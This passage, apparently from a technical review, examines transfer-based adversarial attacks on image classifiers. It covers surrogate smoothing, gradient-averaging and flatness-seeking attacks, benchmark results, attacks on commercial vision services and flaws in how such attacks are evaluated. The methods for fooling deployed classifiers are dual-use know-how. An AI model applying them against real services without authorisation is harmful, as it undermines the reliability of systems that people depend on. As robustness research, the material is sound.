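1. Load the original surrogate weights and the current starting perturbation.
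2. For a few steps, update the perturbation and the weights together.
3. Measure how well the perturbation fools a second model, which can be a randomized version of the surrogate.
4. Use the result to improve the starting perturbation, then repeat from step 1 a small number of times.
5. Run a normal attack from the learned starting point.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate and Inception-v3 as the second network in step 3, the method raised PGD's average success rate against ten ImageNet targets from 13.4% to 18.4%. This increase includes the effect of the better starting point and, because of the second network, some of the benefit of using multiple surrogates.

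In another comparison, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the weights during the final attack. They used only the ResNet-50, with a randomized version of it for step 3, and added momentum and random resizing to the attack. Average success was 46.5% when the weights changed only while the method was learning the starting point, and 49.3% when they also changed during the final attack. The gain was 1.9 percentage points against ordinary convolutional networks, 2.5 against transformers and 4.0 against convolutional networks with adversarial defenses. An attack on one image took 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for the same attack without the method.

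The weight changes did not help against every target. Liu and colleagues also attacked networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, and measured how much the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, so a lower score means a better attack. With a convolutional surrogate called FCN, adapting the weights lowered the average score for two transformers from 33.6 to 32.5 but raised the average for seven other convolutional networks from 2.9 to 3.3.

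Plots of the surrogate's loss looked smoother after about ten weight updates, but the team did not measure curvature. Another explanation is that the updates make the surrogate slightly robust. That would fit the pattern in the street-scene test, since slight adversarial training also had an advantage over SAM against transformers.

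## Smoothing the gradient during the attack

Retraining a surrogate to make it smoother can also change its accuracy and the features it uses. An attacker can avoid these side effects by keeping the weights fixed and smoothing only the gradient that the attack follows. These attacks often transfer better, although some do more than smooth the gradient. Related attacks search for adversarial images where the surrogate's loss is flat, but researchers disagree about whether flatness itself makes those images transfer.

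### Averaging over nearby images

Wu and colleagues, who blamed poor transfer on local roughness in the surrogate's loss, proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image at each step:

$$\bar g(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_xL_F(x+\xi_i,y),\qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $m$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The rest of the attack is unchanged, but each step takes $m$ gradient computations instead of one.

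As the number of noisy copies grows, the averaged gradient $\bar g$ approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss, $L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_\xi[L_F(x+\xi,y)]$. The attacker is in effect using a smoother surrogate with the same weights. If the original gradient is never longer than $M$, the curvature of the smoothed loss is at most about $0.8M/\sigma$. This bound holds even for a ReLU network, whose own gradient has jumps.

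In the earlier example, a ripple of $0.15\sin(10x_2)$ added an entry of 1.5 to a shared gradient of length 1. Averaging over noise multiplies that entry by $e^{-50\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=0.2$, the entry shrinks to 0.20 and the gradient similarity rises from 0.55 to 0.98. With $\sigma=0.02$, the entry is still 1.47, because the noisy copies all lie on the same part of the ripple. The noise must therefore be about as wide as the bumps it is meant to remove, but much stronger noise would start to blur the slope that the two networks share. Using too few copies also leaves random error in the average. With 20 copies and $\sigma=0.2$, this error is typically about 0.23, as large as what remains of the ripple.

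Variance tuning, which Xiaosen Wang and Kun He introduced in 2021, combines this kind of averaging with momentum. It defines a correction

$$V(x)=\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\nabla L_F(x',y)\big]-\nabla L_F(x,y),$$

where $x'$ ranges over a neighbourhood of $x$, and adds it to the gradient before the momentum update:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla L_F(x_t,y)+V(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla L_F(x_t,y)+V(x_t)\rVert_1}.$$

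The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over. In this version, from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the two single-image gradients cancel and leave only the neighbourhood average. Gu and colleagues instead describe a correction from the previous step, so the attack follows $\nabla L_F(x_t)+\bar g(x_{t-1})-\nabla L_F(x_{t-1})$, and the bumps cancel only if the image has moved less than the width of a bump. A later method, the gradient relevance attack, was partly a response to this mismatch.

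The translation-invariant method smooths the gradient across nearby pixels rather than across nearby images. It blurs the gradient as if it were a picture, so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding this blur to a momentum attack reduced average success against seven ordinary networks from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raised success against DiffPure, a defense that cleans images with a generative model, from 13.3% to 32.3%.

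### Smoother backpropagation

Backpropagation computes the input gradient by working backwards through the network and multiplying by the derivative of each layer. The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient come from ReLU's derivative, which switches from 0 to 1 when a unit's input rises above zero. Three attacks soften or remove this switch:

- Linear backpropagation leaves the network's predictions unchanged but treats ReLU as a straight line when it computes the gradient.
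- The intrinsic adversarial attack replaces ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, whose derivative is $s(\beta z)=1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$.
- The backward propagation attack substitutes the derivative of another smooth function, SiLU, which is $s(z)\big[1+z(1-s(z))\big]$.

The table gives the derivative that each method uses for four inputs to a unit:

| Derivative | $z=-2$ | $z=-0.1$ | $z=0.1$ | $z=2$ |
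|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| SiLU | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

In a ResNet, each block adds a correction to its input, $z_{i+1}=z_i+W_{i+1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i^{\top}z_i)$. The true derivative of the block is $I+W_iM_iW_{i+1}$, where the diagonal matrix $M_i$ has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Linear backpropagation drops $M_i$ and uses $I+\alpha_iW_iW_{i+1}$, where the factor $\alpha_i$ corrects for the change in the gradient's size.

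In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, removing the switch from every layer would give each class score the same gradient on every image. That gradient would be perfectly smooth but would contain no information about which units the image activates. Linear backpropagation also does not follow the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, so any improvement could come from a better direction instead of a steadier one.

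Softplus is closer to a pure test of smoothness, because the attacker follows the exact gradient of a slightly smoother network. However, the intrinsic adversarial attack combines Softplus with rescaling the ResNet's corrections, and tunes both changes together. Its stated aim is to align the attack with the distribution of the data. The backward propagation attack is meant to recover parts of the gradient that ReLU discards, but also changes how the gradient passes through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region.

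### Looking for flat regions

An attack can also favor adversarial images whose loss stays high under small changes. Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 8 on the surrogate, but a tiny change could lower it to 1. Another has a loss of 6, and no such change could lower it below 5. PGD would select the first image because its loss is higher. But if the target's loss is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, the second is the safer choice.

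Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Zeyu Qin and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds this preference into the attack:

$$\max_{x'}\;\min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}L_F(x'+n,y).$$

At each stage, the attack first searches for the small change $n$ to $x'$ that most lowers the loss, and so most weakens the attack. It then updates $x'$ using the gradient at $x'+n$. The resulting image has a high loss throughout its neighbourhood, much as the weights SAM finds have a low training loss throughout theirs.

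*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduces a method called PGN, which instead penalizes the gradient norm. In simplified form, the attack maximizes $L_F(x')-\lambda\lVert\nabla L_F(x')\rVert_2$. Computing the penalty's gradient requires the product of the Hessian and the loss gradient's direction, which the attacker can estimate by comparing gradients at two nearby points, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did to measure curvature.

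Success with these attacks supports the smooth-surrogate hypothesis only indirectly, because a rough surrogate can still have a flat loss around an adversarial image, and a smooth one can have a steep loss there. The PGN paper also acknowledges that its evidence for a link between flatness and transfer is experimental and lacks a theoretical analysis. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced a later attack called MEF, has the same limitation.

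### Does flatness guarantee transfer?

Fan and colleagues argue that it does not. They study the change in loss when an image moves from the surrogate $F$ to the target $G$, $D(x)=L_G(x)-L_F(x)$. Their theorem limits its average squared size on adversarial images:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big]\le\;&\mathbb E\big[D(x)^2+C\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\big]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla L_F(x+\delta)\rVert^2\big]\\&+2\,\mathbb E\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\big|\nabla^2L_F(x+\delta)_{ii}\big|\Big].\end{aligned}$$

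The first line measures how much the two models differ on clean images, the second how steep the surrogate's loss is at the adversarial image, and the third how curved it is there. $C$ is at most 1 and depends on how the images are distributed. The theorem assumes that:

- natural images have a bounded probability density, with a bounded gradient;
- an adversarial image is no more likely to occur in nature than the original;
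- the adversarial image has at least as high a loss on the surrogate as on the target;
- the surrogate is a ResNet-like network with ReLU.

Fan and colleagues measure flatness by the size of the gradient. A small gradient does not make the bound small, because the curvature can still be large. They illustrate this with $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at $x=0$, $x\approx1.25$ and $x\approx2.17$, but its curvature at those points has magnitude 2, 6.3 and 18.8.

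This conclusion is narrower than "flatness does not guarantee transfer" suggests. RAP defines flatness by how far the loss can fall within a neighbourhood, which depends on both slope and curvature, so a sharp peak is not flat even if its slope is zero at the top. The curvature term is also close to the smoothness that the smooth-surrogate hypothesis describes, so in this respect the theorem favours smoothness.

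The first line of the bound is a greater obstacle to any guarantee based on flatness. Fan and colleagues expect it to be small when both models classify the clean images well, because similar models should have similar gradients. But accurate models can have very different gradients, as the low similarities that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 show. The theorem is meant for small perturbations, but the bound multiplies the squared gradient difference by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which can reach almost 600 for a change of 16/255 to a standard ImageNet image.

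The theorem's second part is that the target's squared loss is at least $|L_F^2-K|$, where $K$ is the right-hand side of the bound. This does not follow from the first part. Suppose the surrogate's loss $L_F$ is 3, the target's is 1 and $K$ is 4. The squared difference is 4, which the first part allows, but the target's squared loss is 1, which is less than $|3^2-4|=5$. If the squared difference for a single image is at most $K$, it does follow that the target's loss on that image is at least $L_F-\sqrt K$.

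Fan and colleagues turned the bound into an attack called TPA. It maximizes

$$L_F(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\Delta}\lVert\nabla L_F(x+\delta+\Delta,y)\rVert_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is a random change, so the penalty covers the slope throughout a neighbourhood. If the slope is small everywhere in the neighbourhood, the curvature cannot stay large either. The team tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images at 16/255, using 20 steps and a ResNet50 surrogate:

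| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.9% | 82.0% | 43.1% | 55.9% |
| Variance tuning | 89.6% | 86.1% | 54.8% | 57.9% |
| RAP | 95.0% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| TPA | 99.7% | 98.8% | 93.5% | 91.0% |

TPA also led in targeted attacks. DenseNet121 assigned the chosen class to 31.9% of its images, compared with 18.6% for RAP and 4.7% for variance tuning. Its untargeted attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time against AdvIncV3, an adversarially trained network, compared with 60.2% for RAP. In a test on Google's commercial image classifier, a volunteer rated the labels for 100 images on a five-point accuracy scale and gave 79 of them one of the two lowest scores.

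These gains are large, but they do not test the claim that a small gradient at the adversarial image is insufficient. Testing it would require comparing TPA with an attack that penalizes only that gradient, and the baselines did not include one. TPA searches for images whose surroundings are flat, so its success is better evidence for flatness over a neighbourhood than against flatness in general.

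A newer bound makes the role of flatness more explicit. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, extend the work on RAP, treating surrogates and targets as random draws from two distributions of models. Their limit on how badly an adversarial image can do against the targets adds up four main quantities:

1. how badly it does on the surrogates the attacker has;
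2. how much worse it can do on them after a small further change, which is a measure of sharpness;
3. how much the surrogate and target distributions differ in their responses to adversarial images;
4. the error from having only a finite sample of surrogates.

Flatness reduces only the second quantity, so a flat image may still fail on a target that is very different from the surrogates. The fourth quantity has $K-1$ in its denominator, where $K$ is now the number of surrogates. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for an attack that uses a single surrogate, which is how researchers usually test these methods.

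### Results from the 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares most of these attacks under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The averages below leave out the surrogate itself:

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% |
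| Linear backpropagation | 72.1% | 30.7% |
| Intrinsic adversarial attack (softplus) | 70.5% | 33.1% |
| Backward propagation attack (SiLU) | 92.1% | 58.0% |
| RAP | 78.9% | 43.1% |
| PGN | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |

Every method improved on momentum alone. Linear backpropagation and softplus beat variance tuning against convolutional networks but did much worse against transformers. Changing the derivative of ReLU may mostly remove quirks specific to the surrogate's type of architecture, while averaging over images removes more general ones.

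MEF had the best overall average of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, and PGN came second. MEF also searches for flat regions. It samples the neighbourhood of the image to approximate the worst nearby points and reuses gradients to save computation. However, it raised the success rate only from 40.6% to 47.6% against an adversarially trained network.

Other results make it harder to credit flatness alone. GNP also penalizes the gradient norm, but it averaged 42.7% across the same seven targets, compared with 75.7% for PGN, so the details of the method matter a great deal. The common weakness attack uses four surrogates and combines a search for flat regions with a term that aligns the surrogates' gradients. It did worse than averaging the surrogates' predictions. Its success rate against the four transformers was 39.7%, while averaging reached 54.4%.

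Every attack runs for the same number of steps, but methods that sample a neighbourhood need many more gradients per step. Ten steps may also be too few for RAP, which has to run one search inside another.

Among the benchmark's attacks that use an ordinary ResNet-50, the best is OPS, which averages gradients over many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations. It reached 98.7% on the convolutional networks and 94.8% on the transformers. Many of the transformed images are not close neighbours of the original, so OPS not only removes local roughness but also favours perturbations that still work when the image changes considerably.

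### Is it redundant to smooth twice?

If a flatter surrogate and a smoother attack help for the same reason, using both should add little. Gubri and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by running several attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained by SAM with a large neighbourhood. At 4/255, the average success rates against ten targets were:

| Attack | Ordinary surrogate | SAM surrogate |
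|---|---|---|
| No added technique | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Variance tuning | 24.9% | 59.4% |
| RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% |
| Momentum | 26.8% | 59.6% |
| LGV | 53.5% | 54.7% |

Variance tuning raised success by 7 percentage points on the ordinary surrogate and 11 on the SAM surrogate. RAP raised it by 8 points on the ordinary surrogate and 7 on the SAM surrogate. Both attacks therefore still helped on the flatter SAM surrogate, but switching to that surrogate made a much larger difference than either attack. The pattern was similar at other perturbation budgets. With variance tuning, switching to the SAM surrogate raised success from 10.5% to 31.9% at 2/255 and from 43.0% to 78.5% at 8/255.

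Gubri and colleagues conclude that SAM gives the surrogate a more general representation, while RAP keeps the adversarial image from fitting any one representation too closely. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason the two methods may complement each other. SAM smooths the input gradient only weakly, so it leaves plenty of roughness for the attack to remove.

The momentum results fit this second explanation. Momentum barely helped on Miller and Vosoughi's smoother, early-stopped ResNet18, but it still added 11 points on the SAM surrogate, slightly more than on the ordinary surrogate. Much of SAM's benefit may therefore come from something other than a smoother input gradient, such as the higher gradient similarity that Zhang and colleagues measured.

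LGV is the exception, improving by only about one point when it started from the SAM surrogate. It attacks copies of the surrogate saved during extra training at a high learning rate, and that training may undo some of SAM's benefit, as it did in the similar experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* combines the two kinds of smoothing in one attack, which adjusts the surrogate's weights to make the model smoother while it looks for a flat adversarial image. In the 2026 benchmark, this attack averaged 80.9% across the seven ordinary targets, compared with 34.3% for momentum alone and 86.7% for MEF, which doesn't change the surrogate.

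## What smoothness leaves out: gradient agreement, perturbation size and the target

Smoothness alone can't explain the results so far. Label-smoothed surrogates were smoother than ordinary ones but transferred worse, and surrogates trained with SAM often transferred better than those trained with input penalties, even though the penalties produced smoother networks. Comparing many surrogates gives a rough idea of how much smoothness contributes and when other factors matter more.

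### Smoothness and similarity across many surrogates

Zhang and colleagues correlated the success rates of their surrogates with two properties: the surrogate's smoothness, and the similarity between its gradients and the target's. They also ran regressions to see how much of the variation in success the two properties explain together. With an ordinary ResNet50 as the CIFAR-10 target, they found:

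| Perturbation budget | Correlation of success with smoothness | Correlation of success with similarity | Variation explained by similarity alone | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 83.2% | 90.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 70.1% | 88.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 57.6% | 87.9% |

Gradient similarity predicts transfer better than smoothness does when perturbations are small, and about equally well when they are large. Smoothness adds 8 percentage points to what similarity explains at 4/255, and 30 points at 16/255. The figures imply that the correlation between smoothness and similarity was only about 0.3, so the regression could separate their contributions fairly well.

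The other CIFAR-10 targets showed the same trend. On ImageNette, smoothness was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.63, and the two properties together explained 69% to 85% of the variation.

These correlations rest on less evidence than the number of surrogates suggests. The surrogates came from about ten training methods, most used at several strengths. Two networks trained by the same method at neighbouring strengths are nearly the same observation. With ten independent observations, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. By that standard, which is probably too strict, the 0.54 for smoothness at 4/255 could be chance, as could all the ImageNette correlations for smoothness. Nearly all those for similarity would pass.

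The correlations also depend on which methods the team chose. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing all greatly reduced both similarity and success, which alone would produce a strong correlation between the two. Accuracy barely correlated with success, but only because the team kept every surrogate accurate. Including a surrogate as inaccurate as the LeNet that Wu and colleagues tested would have changed that result.

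The regressions therefore show that smoothness and similarity together predict success well among accurate surrogates trained in these ways, but they can't isolate the effect of changing smoothness alone.

### Why the budget matters

Zhang and colleagues explain that smoothness matters more at larger perturbation budgets because the gradients of the surrogate and target models have to stay in agreement over a longer distance from the clean image.

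A calculation shows how this can reverse the ranking of two surrogates. Suppose the rise in the target's loss is proportional to the distance moved times the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients. A rough surrogate has a cosine of 0.20 for the first 4 colour levels, after which its gradient turns and the cosine drops to 0.05. A smooth surrogate has a cosine of 0.14 at every distance.

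| Distance moved | Rise from the rough surrogate | Rise from the smooth surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 8 levels | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 16 levels | 1.40 | 2.24 |

The same reversal occurred when the team attacked DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary ResNet18 and from a smoother one trained with the input gradient penalty:

| Perturbation budget | Untargeted, ordinary | Untargeted, penalized | Targeted, ordinary | Targeted, penalized |
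|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 70.7% | 63.7% | 34.9% | 28.8% |
| 8/255 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| 16/255 | 98.6% | 99.9% | 85.4% | 92.7% |

Against the other three targets, the penalized surrogate was already better at 4/255, by 3 to 13 percentage points in untargeted attacks. The ordinary surrogate's examples fooled DenseNet121 more often than any other target, so its gradients may have matched DenseNet121's unusually well, leaving more similarity for the penalty to reduce. Smoothing does not have to cause such a loss, since the Jacobian penalty raised gradient similarity and produced a surrogate whose examples fooled DenseNet121 84.1% of the time at 4/255.

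### Targets trained in other ways

Gradient similarity ranks surrogates well for a single target, but it is a poor predictor of which targets are easy to fool. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet18 had an average similarity of 0.135 with a VGG16 trained with Cutout and only 0.014 with a label-smoothed VGG16, but its adversarial examples fooled them 76.3% and 72.3% of the time, respectively. Its similarity with an adversarially trained VGG16 was 0.131, but attacks on such networks succeeded at most 51.3% of the time.

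The linear approximation from Demontis and colleagues helps explain this. In it, the rise in the target's loss depends on the size of the target's gradient as well as the cosine. Targets also differ in how much their loss must rise before their answer changes. A robust target has small gradients, so an attacker needs a much larger perturbation to fool it, even when the direction is equally good.

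That should make smoothness more valuable against robust targets, and one result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that it does. The next table compares ResNet18 surrogates by their gradient similarity with an adversarially trained VGG16 and by their untargeted success against a VGG16 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.01:

| Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | Success |
|---|---|---|
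| Ordinary | 0.131 | 51.3% |
| Explicit weight-gradient penalty | 0.162 | 77.1% |
| Adversarial, same as the target | 0.178 | 77.0% |
| SAM | 0.189 | 79.3% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.203 | 83.5% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.224 | 89.2% |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.174 | 91.2% |

Apart from the last row, the success rate broadly rises with similarity. The input gradient penalty had the highest success rate, even though its similarity was lower than that of four other surrogates. Its smoothness is a plausible reason, since the input penalties reduced curvature much more than SAM did. Against an ordinary VGG16, however, the input gradient penalty did not beat SAM at any of the three perturbation budgets.

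An attacker might try to copy the target's training, but a wrong guess can make the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's. Training a surrogate with Mixup made its gradients more similar to those of a Mixup-trained target, but less similar to those of the other five kinds of target.

Defended targets can also reverse the ranking of surrogates. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran attacks with a perturbation size of 16/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one. The NRP defense, like DiffPure, cleans images before classification, but it uses a network trained for the purpose.

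| Target | Errors on clean images | Success, ordinary surrogate | Success, adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 0% | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 0% | 43.6% | 66.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.2% | 22.1% | 62.0% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 21.0% |

Adversarial training makes a surrogate slightly worse against DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 but far better against the adversarially trained network and DiffPure, so a study's conclusion would depend on which of these targets it tested. NRP is the exception among the defended targets. Zhao and colleagues found that NRP is good at removing perturbations that vary gradually across the image but mostly lets through the noisier ones from ordinary surrogates.

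The choice of robust surrogate matters too, since the one in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* fooled DenseNet121 almost every time.

Zhao and colleagues also compared six versions of a surrogate and found that those most similar to the target tended to transfer worse. This does not contradict the regressions, because Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the networks' outputs were, not their gradients. Two networks can produce nearly the same outputs on clean images and still respond very differently to a small change.

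### Tests on commercial services

Commercial image-recognition services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither their architecture nor their training data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method. The tasks were recognizing objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female, though Google's service did not offer the second task. The perturbation budget was about 25/255, large enough for some of the noise to be visible.

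They found no strong link between attack success and either adversarial training or data augmentation. With ResNet surrogates, adversarial training raised the services' error rate on objects by 1 percentage point and lowered their error rates on faces by about 2. Augmentation changed these rates by at most 1 point. For object recognition, the choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in error rates. Adding the surrogate's pre-training and training data to the regression explained only 1.1 points more, and adding the attack method explained a further 24.3.

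Zhang and colleagues used the same code to test their ImageNette surrogates on three of the services and reached a different conclusion:

| Surrogate | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| Training budget 1 | 35.0% | 82.6% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 9.6% | 24.0% |
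| Training budget 5 | 15.6% | 60.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% |

Slight adversarial training helped on Alibaba and Baidu at both attack budgets, 8/255 and 16/255, and on Amazon at 16/255. The surrogate with the large adversarial training budget did worse than the ordinary surrogate on all three services at 8/255. At 16/255 it did better on Alibaba and Amazon and about equally well on Baidu. We would expect this pattern if its gradient is smoother but points in a less useful direction.

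Several features of the study by Mao and colleagues could have hidden an effect like this.

- **One training setting.** They used a single form of adversarial training. Since transfer rises and then falls as the training budget grows, a single setting can look helpful, harmful or neutral.
- **Mostly frozen networks.** Half of their ResNet surrogates for object recognition were pre-trained, and the team retrained only the last layer of these. Adversarial training could therefore change little of how such a network responds to an image.
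- **Averaging over attacks.** Three of the nine attack methods look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. These methods rarely transferred from any surrogate, and they move too short a distance for smoothness to help much.

Mao and colleagues also warn that their regressions show correlations, not causes. Their result is better evidence that the choice of service and attack method can far outweigh the effect of the surrogate's training than that the training has no effect.

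They found that a simpler surrogate isn't always better. Compared with the 11-layer VGG surrogate, the 16-layer one raised the services' error rate by about 8 percentage points, while the 13-layer and 19-layer ones made no difference. So the advice from Demontis and colleagues to use simple surrogates doesn't give a rule about depth.

Success on these services is hard to define because each service returns several labels with confidence scores, and the labels don't match the ImageNet classes. Mao and colleagues matched the labels to the classes by hand and ignored labels scoring below 50% on Google and Amazon or below 10% on Alibaba and Baidu. An untargeted attack succeeds if no acceptable label for the true class remains above the cut-off. A targeted attack succeeds if a label for the target class appears, even if the correct label is still there.

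This can produce strange results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary surrogate's targeted success on Amazon at 8/255 was 23.0%, more than twice its untargeted success. Every other surrogate's targeted success there was between 20% and 30%. Amazon may have returned some of the "wrong" labels without any attack, which would hide differences between surrogates.

### Evaluation faults that could create or hide an effect

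Zhao and colleagues criticize measuring a perturbation only by the largest change to any colour value. Two perturbations with the same largest change can differ greatly in total size, and Mao and colleagues found that total size matters more. Across their attacks, total size, measured by $\ell_2$ length, correlated with the services' error rates at above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change.

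They then tested the effect of perturbation length without using any gradient. They changed every colour value by the full budget, up or down at random, and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. These images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. Many of the gradient-based attacks had lower success rates.

Differences in perturbation size could create an apparent smoothness effect. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of 1.6 levels with a budget of 16. If the gradient for a colour value stays positive, the value rises by all 16 levels. If it is positive for seven steps and negative for three, the value rises by only 6.4. A smoother surrogate has a steadier gradient, so it should produce larger perturbations within the same budget, and these may transfer better whatever their direction.

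The image-quality scores reported by Zhao and colleagues imply that, under the same cap of 16 levels per colour value, the typical change was about 10 for PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 15 for the attack on the adversarially trained one. The greater length did not help against DenseNet-121 or VGG-19, so length can't be the only factor. But capping only the largest change leaves it unclear whether a smooth surrogate gives the attacker a better direction or just a longer perturbation. Giving every perturbation the same $\ell_2$ length would separate these effects.

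Unequal computation is another problem, mainly for attacks that smooth the gradient by averaging. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies often compared attacks that averaged over different numbers of copies of the image. When they gave five such attacks the same number of copies, the oldest, which randomly resizes and pads the image, outperformed the other four, including variance tuning. Some of the reported benefit of smoothing may therefore come from computing more gradients.

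The number of steps also matters. In the same tests, attacks with momentum reached their best transfer within about 10 steps and sometimes got worse after that. Zhao and colleagues gave most other attacks 50 steps to make sure they converged. A short attack could exaggerate the advantage of a smooth surrogate, because an attack on a rough one may need more steps to get past the bumps.

Counting images that the target already misclassifies as successes makes a weak surrogate look better than it is. The adversarially trained target in the earlier table misclassified 22.2% of clean images, and PGD from the ordinary surrogate had a success rate of 22.1%, so the attack achieved essentially nothing. Success rates close to 100%, such as those of SAM and the input penalties on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, can also hide differences between surrogates.

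Weak baselines make new methods look better than they are. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, four later gradient-based attacks did no better on average than plain momentum, which dates from 2018. The benchmark compares attacks more fairly by giving them the same images, budget and number of steps. But its standard tests use an ordinary surrogate, so they can't show whether a smoother one would do better. They also cover smoothing attacks only at a perturbation size of 16/255, where smoothness should matter most.
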